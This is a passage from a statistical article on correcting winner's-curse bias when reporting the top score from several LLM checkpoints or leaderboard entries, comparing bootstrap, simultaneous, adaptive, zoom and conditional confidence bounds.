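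The theorem assumes that items are drawn independently and that models fall into tiers, with exactly equal true scores within a tier and a fixed gap between each tier and the next. Models' scores on the same item may be correlated in any way. For a fixed number of models, if n, m and the number of resamples all grow while m/n goes to zero, subtracting b̂(k) leaves an average bias that shrinks faster than 1/√n, while the uncorrected bias shrinks only at that rate.

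Xu and colleagues describe the exact tiers as an idealisation of models too close to separate. This idealisation leaves out the case that makes the problem non-regular, a nonzero gap of h/√n that shrinks as n grows. For such a gap, the correction converges to the bias that an exact tie would produce, which is larger than the true bias. The theorem therefore supports the method for groups of exactly tied models, but doesn't show that it works for nearly tied ones.

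### Tests against held-out items and known scores

The evidence for unequal models comes from two tests. In the first, Xu and colleagues split each of 14 benchmarks into random halves 200 times. They chose the winner and computed the adjustment on one half, then scored the same model on the other. The absolute value of each benchmark's mean error, averaged over the benchmarks, was 2.38 points before correction and 0.73 after. Halving a benchmark raises the bias by a factor of up to about 1.4, so the 2.38 points overstate the error on the full benchmarks.

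The correction's effect varied widely across individual benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software issues, the mean error fell from 1.96 points to 0.18. On LiveBench's 50 instruction-following tasks, it fell from 7.83 to 3.22, still a large overstatement. On the 50 airline tasks of Tau2-Bench, a test of customer-service agents, an overstatement of 4.35 points became an understatement of 1.59. The correction increased the error on Tau2's telecom tasks and the pooled LiveBench tasks, where the raw error was already below a quarter of a point. These averages come from repeated splits of the same items, so they also depend on which items each benchmark happened to include.

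The second test used 100 synthetic benchmarks with known true scores. Xu and colleagues generated the benchmarks from a statistical model fitted to SWE-bench Verified, and each had 173 models and 472 items. The table gives the results for the winner in percentage points. The root mean squared error includes the bias and the scatter across benchmarks.

| Correction | Average overstatement | Root mean squared error |
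|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 | 1.97 |
| m-out-of-n bootstrap, m = n^0.9 | 0.21 | 1.55 |
| Ordinary bootstrap, m = n | 0.46 | 1.62 |
| Empirical Bayes | 1.10 | 1.75 |
| Repeated half-splits | 0.06 | 1.64 |

The half-split correction averages the error from 200 splits and scales it down for the full benchmark. It leaves the least bias, 0.06 points, but with only 100 synthetic benchmarks this is hard to distinguish from the m-out-of-n bootstrap's 0.21. Its total error is larger than the bootstrap's because it varies more between benchmarks, with a standard deviation of 0.49 points compared with 0.29.

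Empirical Bayes removed only 22% of the bias. Xu and colleagues fitted one distribution to all 173 models, whose scores differ greatly, so the method attributed most of the winner's lead to real ability. A single poor checkpoint caused the same problem in the previous section. Bootstrap corrections are less vulnerable to it, because a model far behind the leaders never wins a resample and so doesn't affect the winner's adjustment.

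The advantage over the ordinary bootstrap is modest, at a quarter of a point in bias and 0.07 points in total error. Most of the error left after correction is sampling noise, which no bias correction can remove.

### One benchmark, two adjustments

Two entries share first place on SWE-bench Verified with 79.2%. Xu and colleagues subtract 0.90 points from each and report 78.3%. In their robustness study, they adjust the first-place score on the same benchmark by 1.12 points.

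Both figures come from the same procedure. The formula gives each rank its own adjustment, which is 1.12 points for rank 1. Because the two leaders have the same score, the main report averages the adjustments for ranks 1 and 2 to give both entries the same correction. That average implies an adjustment of about 0.68 points for rank 2. The theorem applies to each rank's own adjustment, and averaging across a tie is a display convention. The correction for the highest score on the list is therefore 1.12 points, which gives 78.1%.

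The robustness study tests whether dependence between items changes the adjustment. The 500 issues come from 12 code repositories, and issues from the same repository may be hard for the same models. Resampling within repositories gives an adjustment of 1.20 points, and shifting all of a repository's items together gives 1.16. The adjustment is less stable on Tau2's telecom tasks, where grouping the items into their three categories raises it from 0.18 to 1.05 points. Three groups are too few to tell which figure is better.

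The correction is about as large as the margins by which new entries take the lead. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of those increases were smaller than the estimated overstatement in the current leaders' scores.

### 268 items out of 500

For a benchmark of 500 items, the rule m = n^0.9 gives resamples of 268 items, or 54% of the benchmark. The theorem requires this share, n^(−0.1), to approach zero as n grows, but it is still 40% at 10,000 items and reaches 10% only at ten billion. The theorem's limit therefore describes any real benchmark poorly.

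For first place on SWE-bench Verified, the adjustment is 1.12 points with a resample size of m = 268, 1.56 with m = 77 and 1.90 with m = 22, so the corrected score ranges from 78.1% down to 77.3%. The default size gives the smallest adjustment of the six sizes tried on every one of the 14 benchmarks. Xu and colleagues call the default conservative because it gives the lowest estimate of overstatement, but a reader who wants protection from an inflated score would call the larger adjustment conservative.

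With two candidates, a normal approximation gives the correction in closed form. If s is the standard error of the observed gap and T is the gap divided by s, the correction is

s × φ(T × √(m/n)),

where φ is the standard normal density, as before. It is largest when the observed scores are equal, at 0.40 × s, and declines smoothly as the gap grows. In the earlier example of 360 correct answers against 350, s is 1.79 points and T is 1.12. The correction is 0.51 points with m = 268, which turns the leader's 72.0% into 71.5%. With m = 22 it is 0.69 points. One more disputed item changes the result only slightly, whereas it can move the hard-thresholded score by 2 points.

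Averaging this formula over repeated benchmarks gives the remaining bias, which the next table shows for two candidates near 70% on 500 items with independent errors. Entries are in percentage points, and negative entries mean the corrected score is too low.

| True gap (standard errors of one score) | Bias before correction | Bias left, m = 268 | Bias left, m = 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.16 | +0.22 | +0.02 |
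| 1 | 0.90 | +0.05 | −0.22 |
| 2 | 0.43 | −0.23 | −0.66 |
| 3 | 0.12 | −0.30 | −0.91 |
| 4 | 0.02 | −0.21 | −0.93 |

At a tie, resamples of 41 items remove nearly all of the selection bias. Resamples of 268 leave a fifth of it, but their errors elsewhere are small. When two models are ten points apart, selection bias is below 0.01 points, yet the correction subtracts 0.82 points with resamples of 41 and 0.18 with resamples of 268. Simulations by Xu and colleagues match the formula.

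So the departure from the theory is a reasonable compromise, at least for two candidates. In the setting of the previous section's comparison, where s is 1.79 points, the default still overstates the winner's score by 0.14 points at a tie, and never understates it by more than 0.19. Hard thresholding understated it by up to 0.43 points, and soft thresholding by up to 0.93.

The compromise works less well for longer lists if many candidates are tied. Xu and colleagues tested a range of sizes on simulated leaderboards with independent models. With 100 models of equal ability, the default's root mean squared error was 47% to 57% above that of the best size. When true scores were spread over two standard errors, it was within 8% of the best. These figures are averages over all ranks, so they don't show which size is best for the winner. The best size also depends on the spacing of the true scores,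 which cannot be determined from the data.

### A corrected score without an interval

For each benchmark, Xu and colleagues report adjusted scores, the probability that each model takes each rank in a resample, and an interval of ranks containing 80% of that probability. They give no confidence interval for the winner's true score. On SWE-bench Verified, the two joint leaders come first in 30.5% and 29.0% of resamples, and the third-place entry in 26.4%. Both leaders' rank intervals run from 1 to 6.

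They then group models whose rank intervals share at least one rank. This puts 13 of the 173 models in the leading tier at the 80% level, 24 at 95% and 29 at 99%. Xu and colleagues state that the rank intervals summarise the resamples and do not provide simultaneous confidence coverage. The tier is therefore not a confidence set for the best model, and it does not indicate how high any model's true score is.

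A developer could still build a lower bound from the resamples. We calculated how often several such bounds cover the winner's own true score under the normal model with two tied candidates, independent errors and 500 items. The last column gives the number of standard errors each bound subtracts when the winner is far ahead.

| 95% lower bound | Coverage at a tie | Subtracted for a clear winner |
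|---|---|---|
| Naive bound | 90% | 1.645 |
| Bootstrap percentile with m = 268, divided by √n | 91% | 1.645 |
| Bootstrap percentile with m = 22, divided by √n | 93% | 1.645 |
| Bootstrap percentile with m = 268, divided by √m | 98% | 2.25 |
| Corrected score minus 1.645 standard errors, m = 268 | 95% | 1.645 |

The standard percentile bound, which divides by √n, barely improves on the naive one. It fails when the winner's score has a large upward error, and in those cases the observed gap between the candidates is usually large too. The resamples then show a clear leader, so the bound subtracts little more than 1.645 standard errors. Dividing by √m restores the coverage by making every margin 37% larger, which raises 1.645 standard errors to about 2.25. The fixed bound from earlier is also valid for two independent candidates and subtracts only 1.955 standard errors.

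Coverage for the method in the last row stays at about 95% when the true gap is one, two or three standard errors, which is better than its theory would suggest. For the top score on SWE-bench Verified, the standard error is 1.82 points, so the naive lower bound is 76.2% and the corrected one is 75.1%. But neither the theorem of Xu and colleagues nor our calculation establishes 95% coverage for a winner chosen from 173 candidates, because the theorem concerns the average of the corrected score, not its distribution, and the calculation covers only two candidates.

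## Bounds that hold however close the candidates are

Thresholding and smaller resamples both depend on a guess about gaps between candidates that are too small to detect in the data. A safer approach is to work out the interval for every gap consistent with the data and report one wide enough for all of them. This interval is valid whether the candidates are tied, nearly tied or far apart, but it is wider than the naive interval.

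### A union of intervals

Robins proposed an interval of this kind for treatment regimes in 2004. As Laber and colleagues describe it, the method works because all the difficulty comes from not knowing the second-stage contrasts. If the analyst knew them, the first-stage regression would be an ordinary one, and its usual interval would be valid. The contrasts are themselves estimated by an ordinary regression, so a standard confidence region works for them. The analyst takes three steps.

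1. Compute a 99% confidence region for the coefficients of the second-stage contrast.
2. For each value in that region, compute a 96% interval for the first-stage coefficient as if that value were the true one.
3. Report the union of all these intervals.

The union misses the truth only if the region misses the true contrast, which has probability 1%, or if the interval computed at the true contrast misses the truth, which has probability 4%. The union's coverage is therefore at least 95% in large samples, whether or not any patients are tied.

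The two checkpoints from earlier had 360 and 350 correct answers out of 500. The lead of 2.0 points has a standard error of 1.79, so its 99% interval runs from −2.6 to 6.6. The better checkpoint's true score is the average of the two true scores plus half the absolute gap between them. The 96% interval for the average is 67.3% to 74.7%, and half the absolute gap adds between 0 and 3.3 points. The union over all gaps in the 99% interval puts the better checkpoint's true score between 67.3% and 78.0%. This range is 10.8 points wide, compared with 7.9 points for the naive interval.

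In simulated trials by Laber and colleagues, this interval always reached its nominal coverage, and in 6 of 18 experiments it contained the true value every time. It was 1.46 to 2.07 times as wide as their own adaptive interval, which also had adequate coverage. They left it out of their tables because they considered it too wide to be useful.

### The worst case only where patients are nearly tied

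The adaptive confidence interval uses the worst case only for patients whose second-stage treatments may be equally good. A pre-test divides each patient's estimated contrast by its standard error, squares the result, and compares it with a cut-off λ. Patients above the cut-off contribute to the first-stage error as usual. For the others, the contribution depends on the true contrast multiplied by √n, which cannot be determined from the data. The method lets this quantity take any value and finds the largest and smallest first-stage errors that result.

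This gives an upper and a lower bound on the error. Unlike the error, each bound has a limiting distribution that is the same under every local alternative, so the ordinary bootstrap works for both. The analyst builds an interval around the estimate from the 97.5th percentile of the bootstrapped upper bound and the 2.5th percentile of the bootstrapped lower bound. The interval's coverage approaches exactly 95% if no patient is tied and is at least 95% otherwise.

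The theory requires λ to grow without limit, but more slowly than the sample size. Laber and colleagues tried a fixed rule, λ = √(log log n), and a multiple of it chosen by a double bootstrap. The table gives the average width of 95% intervals for the first treatment's effect in four of their simulated trials of 150 patients each.

| Model: true second-stage contrasts | Ordinary bootstrap | Adaptive, fixed λ | Adaptive, tuned λ | m-out-of-n bootstrap |
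|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: all zero | 0.385 | 0.490 | 0.442 | 0.443 |
| 3: half zero, half large | 0.430 | 0.481 | 0.470 | 0.474 |
| A: a quarter small, the rest large | 0.451 | 0.474 | 0.474 | 0.482 |
| B: half zero, half moderate | 0.428 | 0.484 | 0.473 | 0.488 |

The tuned interval was 15% wider than the ordinary bootstrap's when the treatments were tied for every patient and 5% wider in model A. The extra width was larger with three second-stage treatments. When all contrasts were zero, the tuned intervals were 26% wider than the ordinary bootstrap's and covered the truth 98.7% of the time, while the fixed rule's were 57% wider and covered it 99.9% of the time.

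### From the adaptive interval to a list of candidates

A developer with a fixed list of candidates doesn't need the regression, and the adaptive interval then takes a simple form. For candidate j, let μⱼ be the true score, μ̂ⱼ the observed score and Zⱼ = √n(μ̂ⱼ − μⱼ) the scaled error. Write gⱼ for √n × μⱼ, so that differences between the gⱼ are the scaled gaps. As an estimate of the best candidate's true score θ, the winner's score has the scaled error

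max(Z + g) − max(g),

where each maximum runs over the candidates. No single Zⱼ + gⱼ can exceed the largest Z plus the largest g, so for any gaps

max(Z + g) − max(g) ≤ max(Z),

with equality when all the gⱼ are the same. The worst case for a lower bound is therefore an exact tie. Since the adaptive interval takes the worst case over the near-tied candidates only, its one-sided version is

lower bound = winner's score − q/√n,

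where q is the 95th percentile of the largest Zⱼ among the near-tied candidates.

The adaptive interval's lower end is the classical simultaneous bound from the theory of multiple comparisons, with the clearly worse candidates left out. The two bounds are the same when every candidate counts as near-tied. The classical bound subtracts q/√n from every candidate's score. With probability 95%, all the resulting bounds lie below the candidates' true scores, because this happens exactly when the largest error is at most q/√n.

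The derivation started from θ, but the simultaneous bound also covers the winner's own true score, because the winner's error is one of the errors on the list and cannot exceed the largest of them. This holds for any selection rule. The developer may keep the candidate with the highest score, the cheapest model within a point of it, or the one a colleague prefers. The list must, however, contain every candidate that could have been chosen on the basis of these items. That includes a prompt dropped in the first week for scoring badly on them, but not one rejected on other data.

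A lower bound for the winner also holds for the best candidate, but an upper bound may not. In the two-model simulation of Xu and colleagues, the true scores are 50.0% and 50.5%. When the worse model wins, an upper bound of 50.2% is correct for the winner but too low for the best candidate. Conversely, the lower end of Robins's union, 67.3%, is a bound for the better checkpoint and may not hold for the one the developer kept.

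If the developer keeps the highest score and the standard errors are about equal, the naive upper limit is valid for both targets, and only the lower limit needs correcting. The winner's observed score is at least as high as the best candidate's, so adding the usual margin to it reaches θ at least as often as an ordinary upper limit would. Zrnic and Fithian (2022), in *Locally Simultaneous Inference*, make the same point, citing work by Benjamini and colleagues, and add that a two-sided interval for the winner of two independent candidates needs no correction. At an exact tie, the naive 95% interval covers the winner's true score with probability 0.975² − 0.025² = 0.95. But almost all of its misses are at the lower end, so a developer who checked only two-sided coverage would not notice that the naive one-sided 95% lower bound fails about 10% of the time.

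The developer can compute the critical value from the table of item marks with the ordinary bootstrap, which works here because the largest error doesn't involve the gaps between candidates. For each draw, the developer samples items with replacement, subtracts each candidate's original score from its resampled score, divides by that candidate's standard error, and records the largest result. The 95th percentile of these results over several thousand draws is the number of standard errors to subtract. Each draw keeps all the candidates' marks on an item together, so the result accounts for the correlation between candidates.

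### Ten candidates on 500 items

For ten candidates with independent errors, the critical value c must satisfy Φ(c)¹⁰ = 0.95, which gives 2.57 instead of 1.645. With true scores near 70% on 500 items, the standard error is 2.05 points, so the bound lies 5.3 points below the winner's observed score instead of 3.4.

When the candidates are tied, the correction loosens the bound less than this suggests, because the developer subtracts it from a score that selection has already raised. If all ten have a true score of 70%, the winner's observed score averages 73.2% and the simultaneous bound averages 67.9%. The ordinary bound for a single candidate fixed in advance averages 66.6%. The winner's bound is therefore closer to the true score on average, and it still covers the true score 95% of the time.

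These bounds apply the full correction for selection even when one candidate is clearly best. If one candidate scores 73% and the other nine score 60%, selection adds almost nothing to the winner's score, yet the lower bound is 1.9 points lower than necessary and falls below the true score 99.5% of the time. The developer would need 2.4 times as many items to bring the margin back to 3.4 points.

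Correlation between the candidates reduces the margin. With the decomposition used earlier for the selection bias, the critical value is the 95th percentile of √ρ × X + √(1 − ρ) × M, where X is a standard normal variable and M is the largest of K independent standard normal variables. The next table gives the margin in percentage points for a standard error of 2.05.

| Candidates | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
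|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| 20 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 4.8 |
| 100 | 6.7 | 6.2 | 5.4 |

At ρ = 0.8, ten candidates need the same margin as about four independent ones, and a hundred need the same as about twelve. The margin also grows slowly with the number of candidates, so if a developer isn't sure whether to count 20 or 100, choosing the wrong one changes the margin by only 0.6 points at this correlation.

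For the two checkpoints with 360 and 350 correct answers, whose correlation is 0.61, the critical value is 1.90. The simultaneous lower bound for the leader is 68.2%, which is 0.5 percentage points below the naive bound of 68.7%.

### How much correlation to assume

Outsiders who see only the published winner cannot compute the critical value, because the losing candidates' marks are private. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, ask how many hidden candidates there could be with a published lead over a rival still statistically significant. They use 27 as a reference number because Meta privately tested that many variants before releasing Llama 4. They apply the formula above to leads over the rival, a calculation that goes back to Dunnett's 1955 test for comparing several treatments with a control. At a correlation of 0.5 with the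 rival, 27 variants require the same critical value as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar the variants are to one another.

Real candidates are not equally correlated, and their average correlation is not a safe substitute. A family of near-copies plus one unusual variant has a high average correlation, but the unusual variant still has a separate chance of a lucky score. The smallest correlation between any two variants is safe because, by Slepian's inequality, raising any pair's correlation never increases the chance that the maximum exceeds a threshold when errors are normal with equal variances.

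The correlation must also be that of the score being reported, which matters when the score averages several benchmarks. Yang and Chen fine-tuned five versions of a small Qwen model and scored them on MMLU, which has about 14,000 questions from 57 subjects, and GSM8K, which has 1,319 maths problems. The typical correlation between two versions was 0.90 when all the items were pooled, but only 0.46 for the equally weighted average of the two benchmarks. The average's correlation was lower because the versions agree much less on GSM8K, which has fewer items and so contributes 91% of the average's sampling variance. For ten candidates, lowering the correlation from 0.90 to 0.46 raises the critical value from 2.08 to 2.47. When Yang and Chen resampled whole MMLU subjects instead of single questions, the correlation of the average rose to 0.92. The right correlation therefore depends on whether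 the developer regards the subjects as fixed or as a sample of possible subjects. A bootstrap of the reported score uses the right correlation automatically, provided it resamples the right units.

They then audited 394 leads between neighbouring entries from different providers on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Only three were significant even without a correction for selection, and the median lead was 0.17 standard errors. The top entry's lead of 2.61 standard errors would remain significant with up to 17 hidden candidates if every pair had a correlation of at least 0.56, or up to 8 after allowing for estimation error in the other inputs. With 27 hidden candidates, the correlation would have to be at least 0.69 without that allowance and 0.85 with it. In 12 families of related models on the same leaderboard, the average correlation within a family ranged from 0.66 to 0.86,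 but the least similar pair had a correlation of 0.57. These figures describe public models, so they can't show how similar a provider's private variants are.

Like the simultaneous bound, Yang and Chen's method allows any rule for selecting from a fixed family of candidates. It does not cover candidates that a developer creates in response to benchmark scores.

### Removing clear losers

A candidate 30 points behind the winner had no real chance of winning, so widening the bound on its account seems wasteful. The adaptive interval removes such candidates with a pre-test, but the fixed cut-off of Laber and colleagues is low. With 500 items, √(log log n) is 1.35, so the pre-test removes a candidate once its gap to the winner exceeds 1.16 standard errors of that gap. When two candidates are exactly tied, this happens 25% of the time. For two tied candidates with independent errors, we calculate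 that if the developer subtracts 1.645 standard errors when the other candidate is removed and 1.955 when it is not, the bound covers the winner's true score 92% of the time. The naive bound covers it 90% of the time. A larger benchmark barely helps, because even with a billion items the cut-off is only 1.32 standard errors. The full adaptive interval repeats the pre-test in every bootstrap resample, which gives more protection, but Laber and colleagues found that its performance can be sensitive to λ.

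Zrnic and Fithian give a rule with guaranteed coverage when the distribution of the errors is known. They divide the permitted 5% error into two parts. They use a small part, ν, to find the candidates that could plausibly have won, and the remainder for a simultaneous bound over only those candidates. Suppose that, with probability 1 − ν, no score is off by more than r. Two samples from the same population can then differ by at most 2r in each candidate's score, and by at most 4r in the gap between two candidates. Any candidate within 4r of the winner might have won with a different sample, so the bound must include it. The other candidates can be left out, even though they were identified from the same data.

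For ten independent candidates and ν = 0.5%, r is 3.48 standard errors, so on 500 items a candidate must trail by 28.5 points before the developer can ignore it. The developer can also work with the errors in the gaps between scores, as Zrnic and Fithian do in an example with two candidates, which removes the error that all candidates share. We calculate that with ten candidates this lowers the required gap to about 22 points for independent errors and 10 points at ρ = 0.8. If the other nine all trail by more than that, the developer subtracts 1.70 standard errors, almost the same as for a candidate fixed in advance.

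*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024), a later paper, avoids splitting the error. Its zoom correction tests every possible set of true scores against the data. Each test allows large errors in candidates far below the best one, since those errors could hardly change the winner. This leaves nearly all of the permitted 5% for the candidates near the top. The interval for the winner contains every value its true score takes in the sets that pass. The interval's lower end is at least as far from the observed score as its upper end, and the interval approaches the naive one when the winner is far ahead. It also covers the highest true score among the candidates.

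The simple version of the method makes no assumption about correlation. It starts from the Bonferroni interval, which divides the 5% equally among the candidates, and changes it only if some candidate trails the winner by more than four times the interval's lower margin. With ten candidates and a two-sided 95% interval, that margin is 5.8 points, so a candidate must trail by more than 23 points to change the interval. If eight of the ten trail by 33 points and one by 2, the lower end moves from 5.8 to 4.6 points below the winner's score, which is the Bonferroni margin for two candidates.

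Removing low-scoring models therefore helps on a public leaderboard where scores range from 20% to 80%. It rarely changes anything for ten checkpoints of one training run, so the developer can use the full simultaneous bound there and avoid choosing a cut-off.

### Bounds for classifiers chosen on their evaluation data

Rink and Brannath (2023), in *Post-Selection Confidence Bounds for Prediction Performance*, apply simultaneous bounds to machine-learning models and compare them with standard practice, which is to choose one model on validation data and score only that model on a separate evaluation set. They instead use the validation data to select several promising models and the evaluation data to pick the winner, then compute a lower bound that accounts for that last choice.

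Their method replaces the normal approximation with bootstrap tilting. The analyst first resamples the evaluation items and scores every preselected model on each resample. Each score is then converted to a percentile among the same model's resampled scores, so that different models can be compared on one scale. The distribution of the highest percentile in each resample determines how strict the test of the winner must be. For ten independent models, a 95% bound requires the 99.5th percentile. Similar models require a lower percentile. The analyst then gives more weight to the items that the winner got wrong, until a sample drawn with those weights would beat the winner's observed score only rarely, which in the ten-model example means 0.5% of the time. The winner's score under those weights is the lower bound.

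The simulations used 5,000 runs per setting, each training 100 versions of the lasso, a regression classifier, with different penalty strengths. The evaluation sets had 50 or 100 observations for accuracy and 100 or 150 for the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a classifier ranks cases. Across all settings, the tilting bounds reached 95% coverage more reliably than the alternatives, which included normal, Wilson and exact binomial intervals corrected for the number of models. The tilting bounds were somewhat conservative in the simpler settings. The chosen model was slightly better than under the standard practice, and for accuracy the lower bounds were at least as high, but the advantage shrank as samples grew.

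Rink and Brannath also classified breast tissue samples as malignant or benign, holding out 175 samples for evaluation. The winner's accuracy was 96.0% under every procedure. The next table gives the 95% lower bounds.

| Procedure | Tilting bound |
|---|---|
| One model chosen on validation data | 92.9% |
| Several models, adjusted for their correlation, two preselection rules | 92.0% and 92.8% |
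| Several models, adjusted as if independent, same two rules | 90.7% and 91.3% |

Choosing among several models loosens the confidence bound, but accounting for the correlation between them removed most of that loosening. The lasso versions differed only in their penalty, so they were probably as similar to one another as neighbouring checkpoints are.

The tilting method matters most for small or nearly solved benchmarks, where the normal approximation is poor. Suppose ten independent candidates each have a true score of 95% on 100 items. The best of them has a 31% chance of answering at least 99 correctly. With 99 correct, the standard error is 0.99 points, and the normal bound, using a critical value of 2.57 to correct for the ten candidates, is 96.4%, which is above the true score. Despite the correction, the normal bound therefore has only 69% coverage. An exact binomial bound, also corrected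 for ten candidates, is 92.8% for 99 correct answers and 94.9% for a perfect score, so in this example it never exceeds the true score. Tilting gives similar results to the exact bound for right-or-wrong marks, but it cannot handle a perfect score because there are no wrong items to weight more heavily. Rink and Brannath recommend the exact bound in that case.

### Confidence sets for the best candidate

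A lower bound on the winner's score doesn't show whether the winner is the best candidate. Multiple comparisons with the best, an older statistical method, constructs a set of candidates that contains the truly best one with probability 95%. It removes a candidate only if some other candidate leads it on the benchmark by more than c standard errors of the gap between them. No candidate has a higher true score than the best one, so the method removes the best one only if the error in one of its measured gaps exceeds c standard errors. The constant c is therefore the 95th percentile of the largest of these errors, measured in standard errors.

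Because the method compares candidates on the same items, it benefits more from correlation than the lower bound does. With ten candidates near 70% on 500 items, c is about 2.42. The set contains every candidate within 7.0 points of the top score if errors are independent, but only those within 3.1 points at ρ = 0.8. The zoom correction also gives a set for the best candidate, but its simple version ignores correlation and would include every candidate within 11.5 points.

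*The Leaderboard Lottery*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, applies a bootstrap version of the method to data calibrated to version 2 of the Open LLM Leaderboard. The reported winner was the truly best model between 0% and 58% of the time when the prompts were resampled. On the six tasks, the 95% confidence sets for the best model contained 8 to 35 models and reached their nominal coverage.

The range of 0% to 58% does not measure how much a score is overstated. Among ten nearly equal models, the best one wins about one time in ten, and choosing another makes very little difference. The large sets show that a claim to have the best model is often unsupported, but they don't show how much too high the winner's score is or provide a lower bound for it.

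Other methods give each model an interval of plausible ranks, which requires comparing every pair of models. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) uses data on 395 models from the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, where one such method involves 155,630 one-sided tests. That method corrects for the number of tests with either Holm's step-by-step procedure or a bootstrap of the largest difference. A developer who only wants to know which candidates might be best needs far fewer comparisons. Neuhof and Benjamini, in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, adapt rank intervals to different sources of uncertainty and find that rankings on MMLU vary substantially between subjects. A set of possible best candidates that accounts only for the choice of questions may therefore be too small for a claim about performance on new subjects.

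A developer can use the set and the simultaneous bound together by choosing the cheapest candidate in the set and reporting its simultaneous lower bound. No further correction is needed because the bound holds for any rule for choosing from the list. With ten candidates at ρ = 0.8, if the cheapest one in the set scored 71.0%, its lower bound would be 66.4%.

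## Bounds that condition on which candidate won

A simultaneous bound subtracts the same margin whether the winner leads by half a point or by ten, although a ten-point lead is unlikely to be luck. Conditional inference takes the lead into account by considering only the samples in which this candidate wins. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey developed it in *Inference on Winners* (2023) for policy choices, such as picking the best of several job-training sites. It works for any list of candidates whose scores are approximately normal with a known or estimated covariance.

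### The part of the curve above the runner-up

Suppose first that the candidates' errors are independent. Let X be the winner's observed score, R the runner-up's, μ the winner's true score and σ the standard error. Without selection, the winner's score would be normal around μ. A candidate that beat a runner-up at R must have scored above R, so its score follows only the part of the normal curve to the right of R, rescaled to a total probability of one. Given that it won, the probability of a score of at least X is

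p(μ) = Φ((μ − X)/σ) / Φ((μ − R)/σ).

This ratio rises with μ. When μ is the winner's true score, the ratio is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so it falls below 0.05 in exactly 5% of the samples in which this candidate wins. The 95% lower bound is therefore the μ that makes the ratio 0.05. Setting the ratio to 0.5 gives a median-unbiased estimate, which is as likely to be above the true score as below it. Setting it to 0.025 and 0.975 gives the ends of a 95% interval. The formula does not include the number of candidates or any score below the runner-up's.

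Hirano and Porter's impossibility result for quantiles does not rule this out, because it concerns the true score of the best candidate, whereas μ is the true score of whichever candidate won.

### Half a point ahead

Suppose the winner scores 72.0%, the runner-up 71.5%, and the standard error is 2.05 points. The 95% lower bounds are 46.7% for the conditional method, 68.0% for the simultaneous method with two candidates, and 68.6% for the naive method. The conditional median-unbiased estimate, 66.6%, is also below the simultaneous bound. The next table shows how the conditional bound and estimate change with the lead when the winner's score stays at 72.0%.

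| Lead over the runner-up (points) | Median-unbiased estimate | Conditional 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66.6% | 46.7% |
| 1 | 69.7% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 71.3% | 65.3% |
| 4 | 71.9% | 68.0% |
| 6 | 72.0% | 68.5% |
| 8 | 72.0% | 68.6% |

With a lead of 8 points, the conditional bound matches the naive bound to the nearest tenth of a point. The conditional bound is higher than the simultaneous bound only when the lead exceeds about 4.0 points. If two independent candidates are equally good, the lead is smaller than this threshold in 84% of samples.

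*Selective inference is easier with p-values* (Sood, 2024) explains the collapse at near-ties by comparing tail probabilities. The 95% bound is the true score at which a result of 72.0% or more is one-twentieth as likely as a result of 71.5% or more. The two probabilities are similar when the true score is near 70%. The first falls to one-twentieth of the second only when the true score is about 12 standard errors below the winner's score.

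A candidate with a true score of 47% would almost never reach 71.5%, but when it did, it would usually exceed that score by very little. Given a win, a narrow margin is therefore compatible with a very weak candidate. The probability that a 47% candidate would win this way is below one in 10³⁰, which would ordinarily rule it out, but conditioning on the win discards that evidence.

For small leads, the bound lies roughly σ² × ln(20)/lead below the runner-up's score, so halving the lead doubles the distance. On 500 items, a lead of one item gives a bound of about 9%. The normal approximation is unreliable this far from the centre, so neither 9% nor 47% is exact, but Sood expects large distances for many other distributions too. Leads close to zero are common enough to make the average distance infinite. Zrnic and Fithian cite a proof by Kivaranovic and Leeb that conditional intervals have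 infinite expected length in common selection problems.

A strong runner-up can prevent a developer from showing that the winner clears a threshold. Suppose an assessor requires evidence that the winner's true score exceeds 65%. If the true score were exactly 65%, the probability of scoring at least the winner's 72.0% would be 0.0003, and the probability of scoring at least the runner-up's 71.5% would be 0.0008. The simultaneous method requires the first probability to be below 0.025, so the winner passes. The conditional method divides the first probability by the second and gets 0.42, which is too large to reject a true score of 65%. If the runner-up had scored 60%, the winner would have passed under the conditional method too.

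### When the candidates answer the same items

Correlation between the candidates' errors moves the cut-off. If the winner had scored one point lower because of its own error, a rival whose error has correlation ρ with it would on average have scored ρ points lower too. The winner could therefore have lost more than its observed lead and still have come first. With equal standard errors, Andrews and colleagues' formula for the cut-off becomes

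cut-off = largest value, over the other candidates j, of X − (X − Xⱼ)/(1 − ρⱼ),

where ρⱼ is the correlation between candidate j's error and the winner's. This cut-off replaces R in the ratio.

At ρ = 0.8, a lead of 0.5 points counts as 2.5 points, which raises the conditional bound in the example from 46.7% to 66.5%, still below the simultaneous bound of 68.2%. The conditional bound now exceeds the simultaneous bound when the lead is above about 0.9 points, but the lead between two equally good candidates is smaller than that in 52% of samples.

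The runner-up does not always set the cut-off. A near-copy of the winner that trails by 0.5 points with a correlation of 0.9 counts as 5 points behind. A less similar model that trails by 1.5 points with a correlation of 0.5 counts as 3 points behind, so it sets the cut-off instead. If the standard errors differ, a strongly correlated candidate can also set an upper cut-off.

The method can work well on a real benchmark. For the two checkpoints with 360 and 350 correct answers out of 500, the 2-point lead counts as 5.3 points. The conditional bound is 68.5%, between the simultaneous bound of 68.2% and the naive one of 68.7%.

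### The hybrid interval

Andrews and colleagues keep the interval from becoming so wide by combining it with a simultaneous one. The analyst first computes a 99.5% simultaneous interval for the winner's true score, then repeats the conditional calculation, restricted to samples in which this interval contains that score. The restriction removes the far tails of the normal curve, so the resulting interval always stays inside the simultaneous one. Since the first step uses 0.5 percentage points of the permitted 5% error, the second step uses an error rate of 4.52% instead of 5%.

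For the winner at 72.0% with one independent rival, the 99.5% interval runs from 65.8% to 78.2%. If the winner leads by half a point, the hybrid lower bound also rounds to 65.8%, compared with 46.7% for the conditional bound. The hybrid bound rises to 66.3% for a lead of 2 points and 68.5% for a lead of 8.

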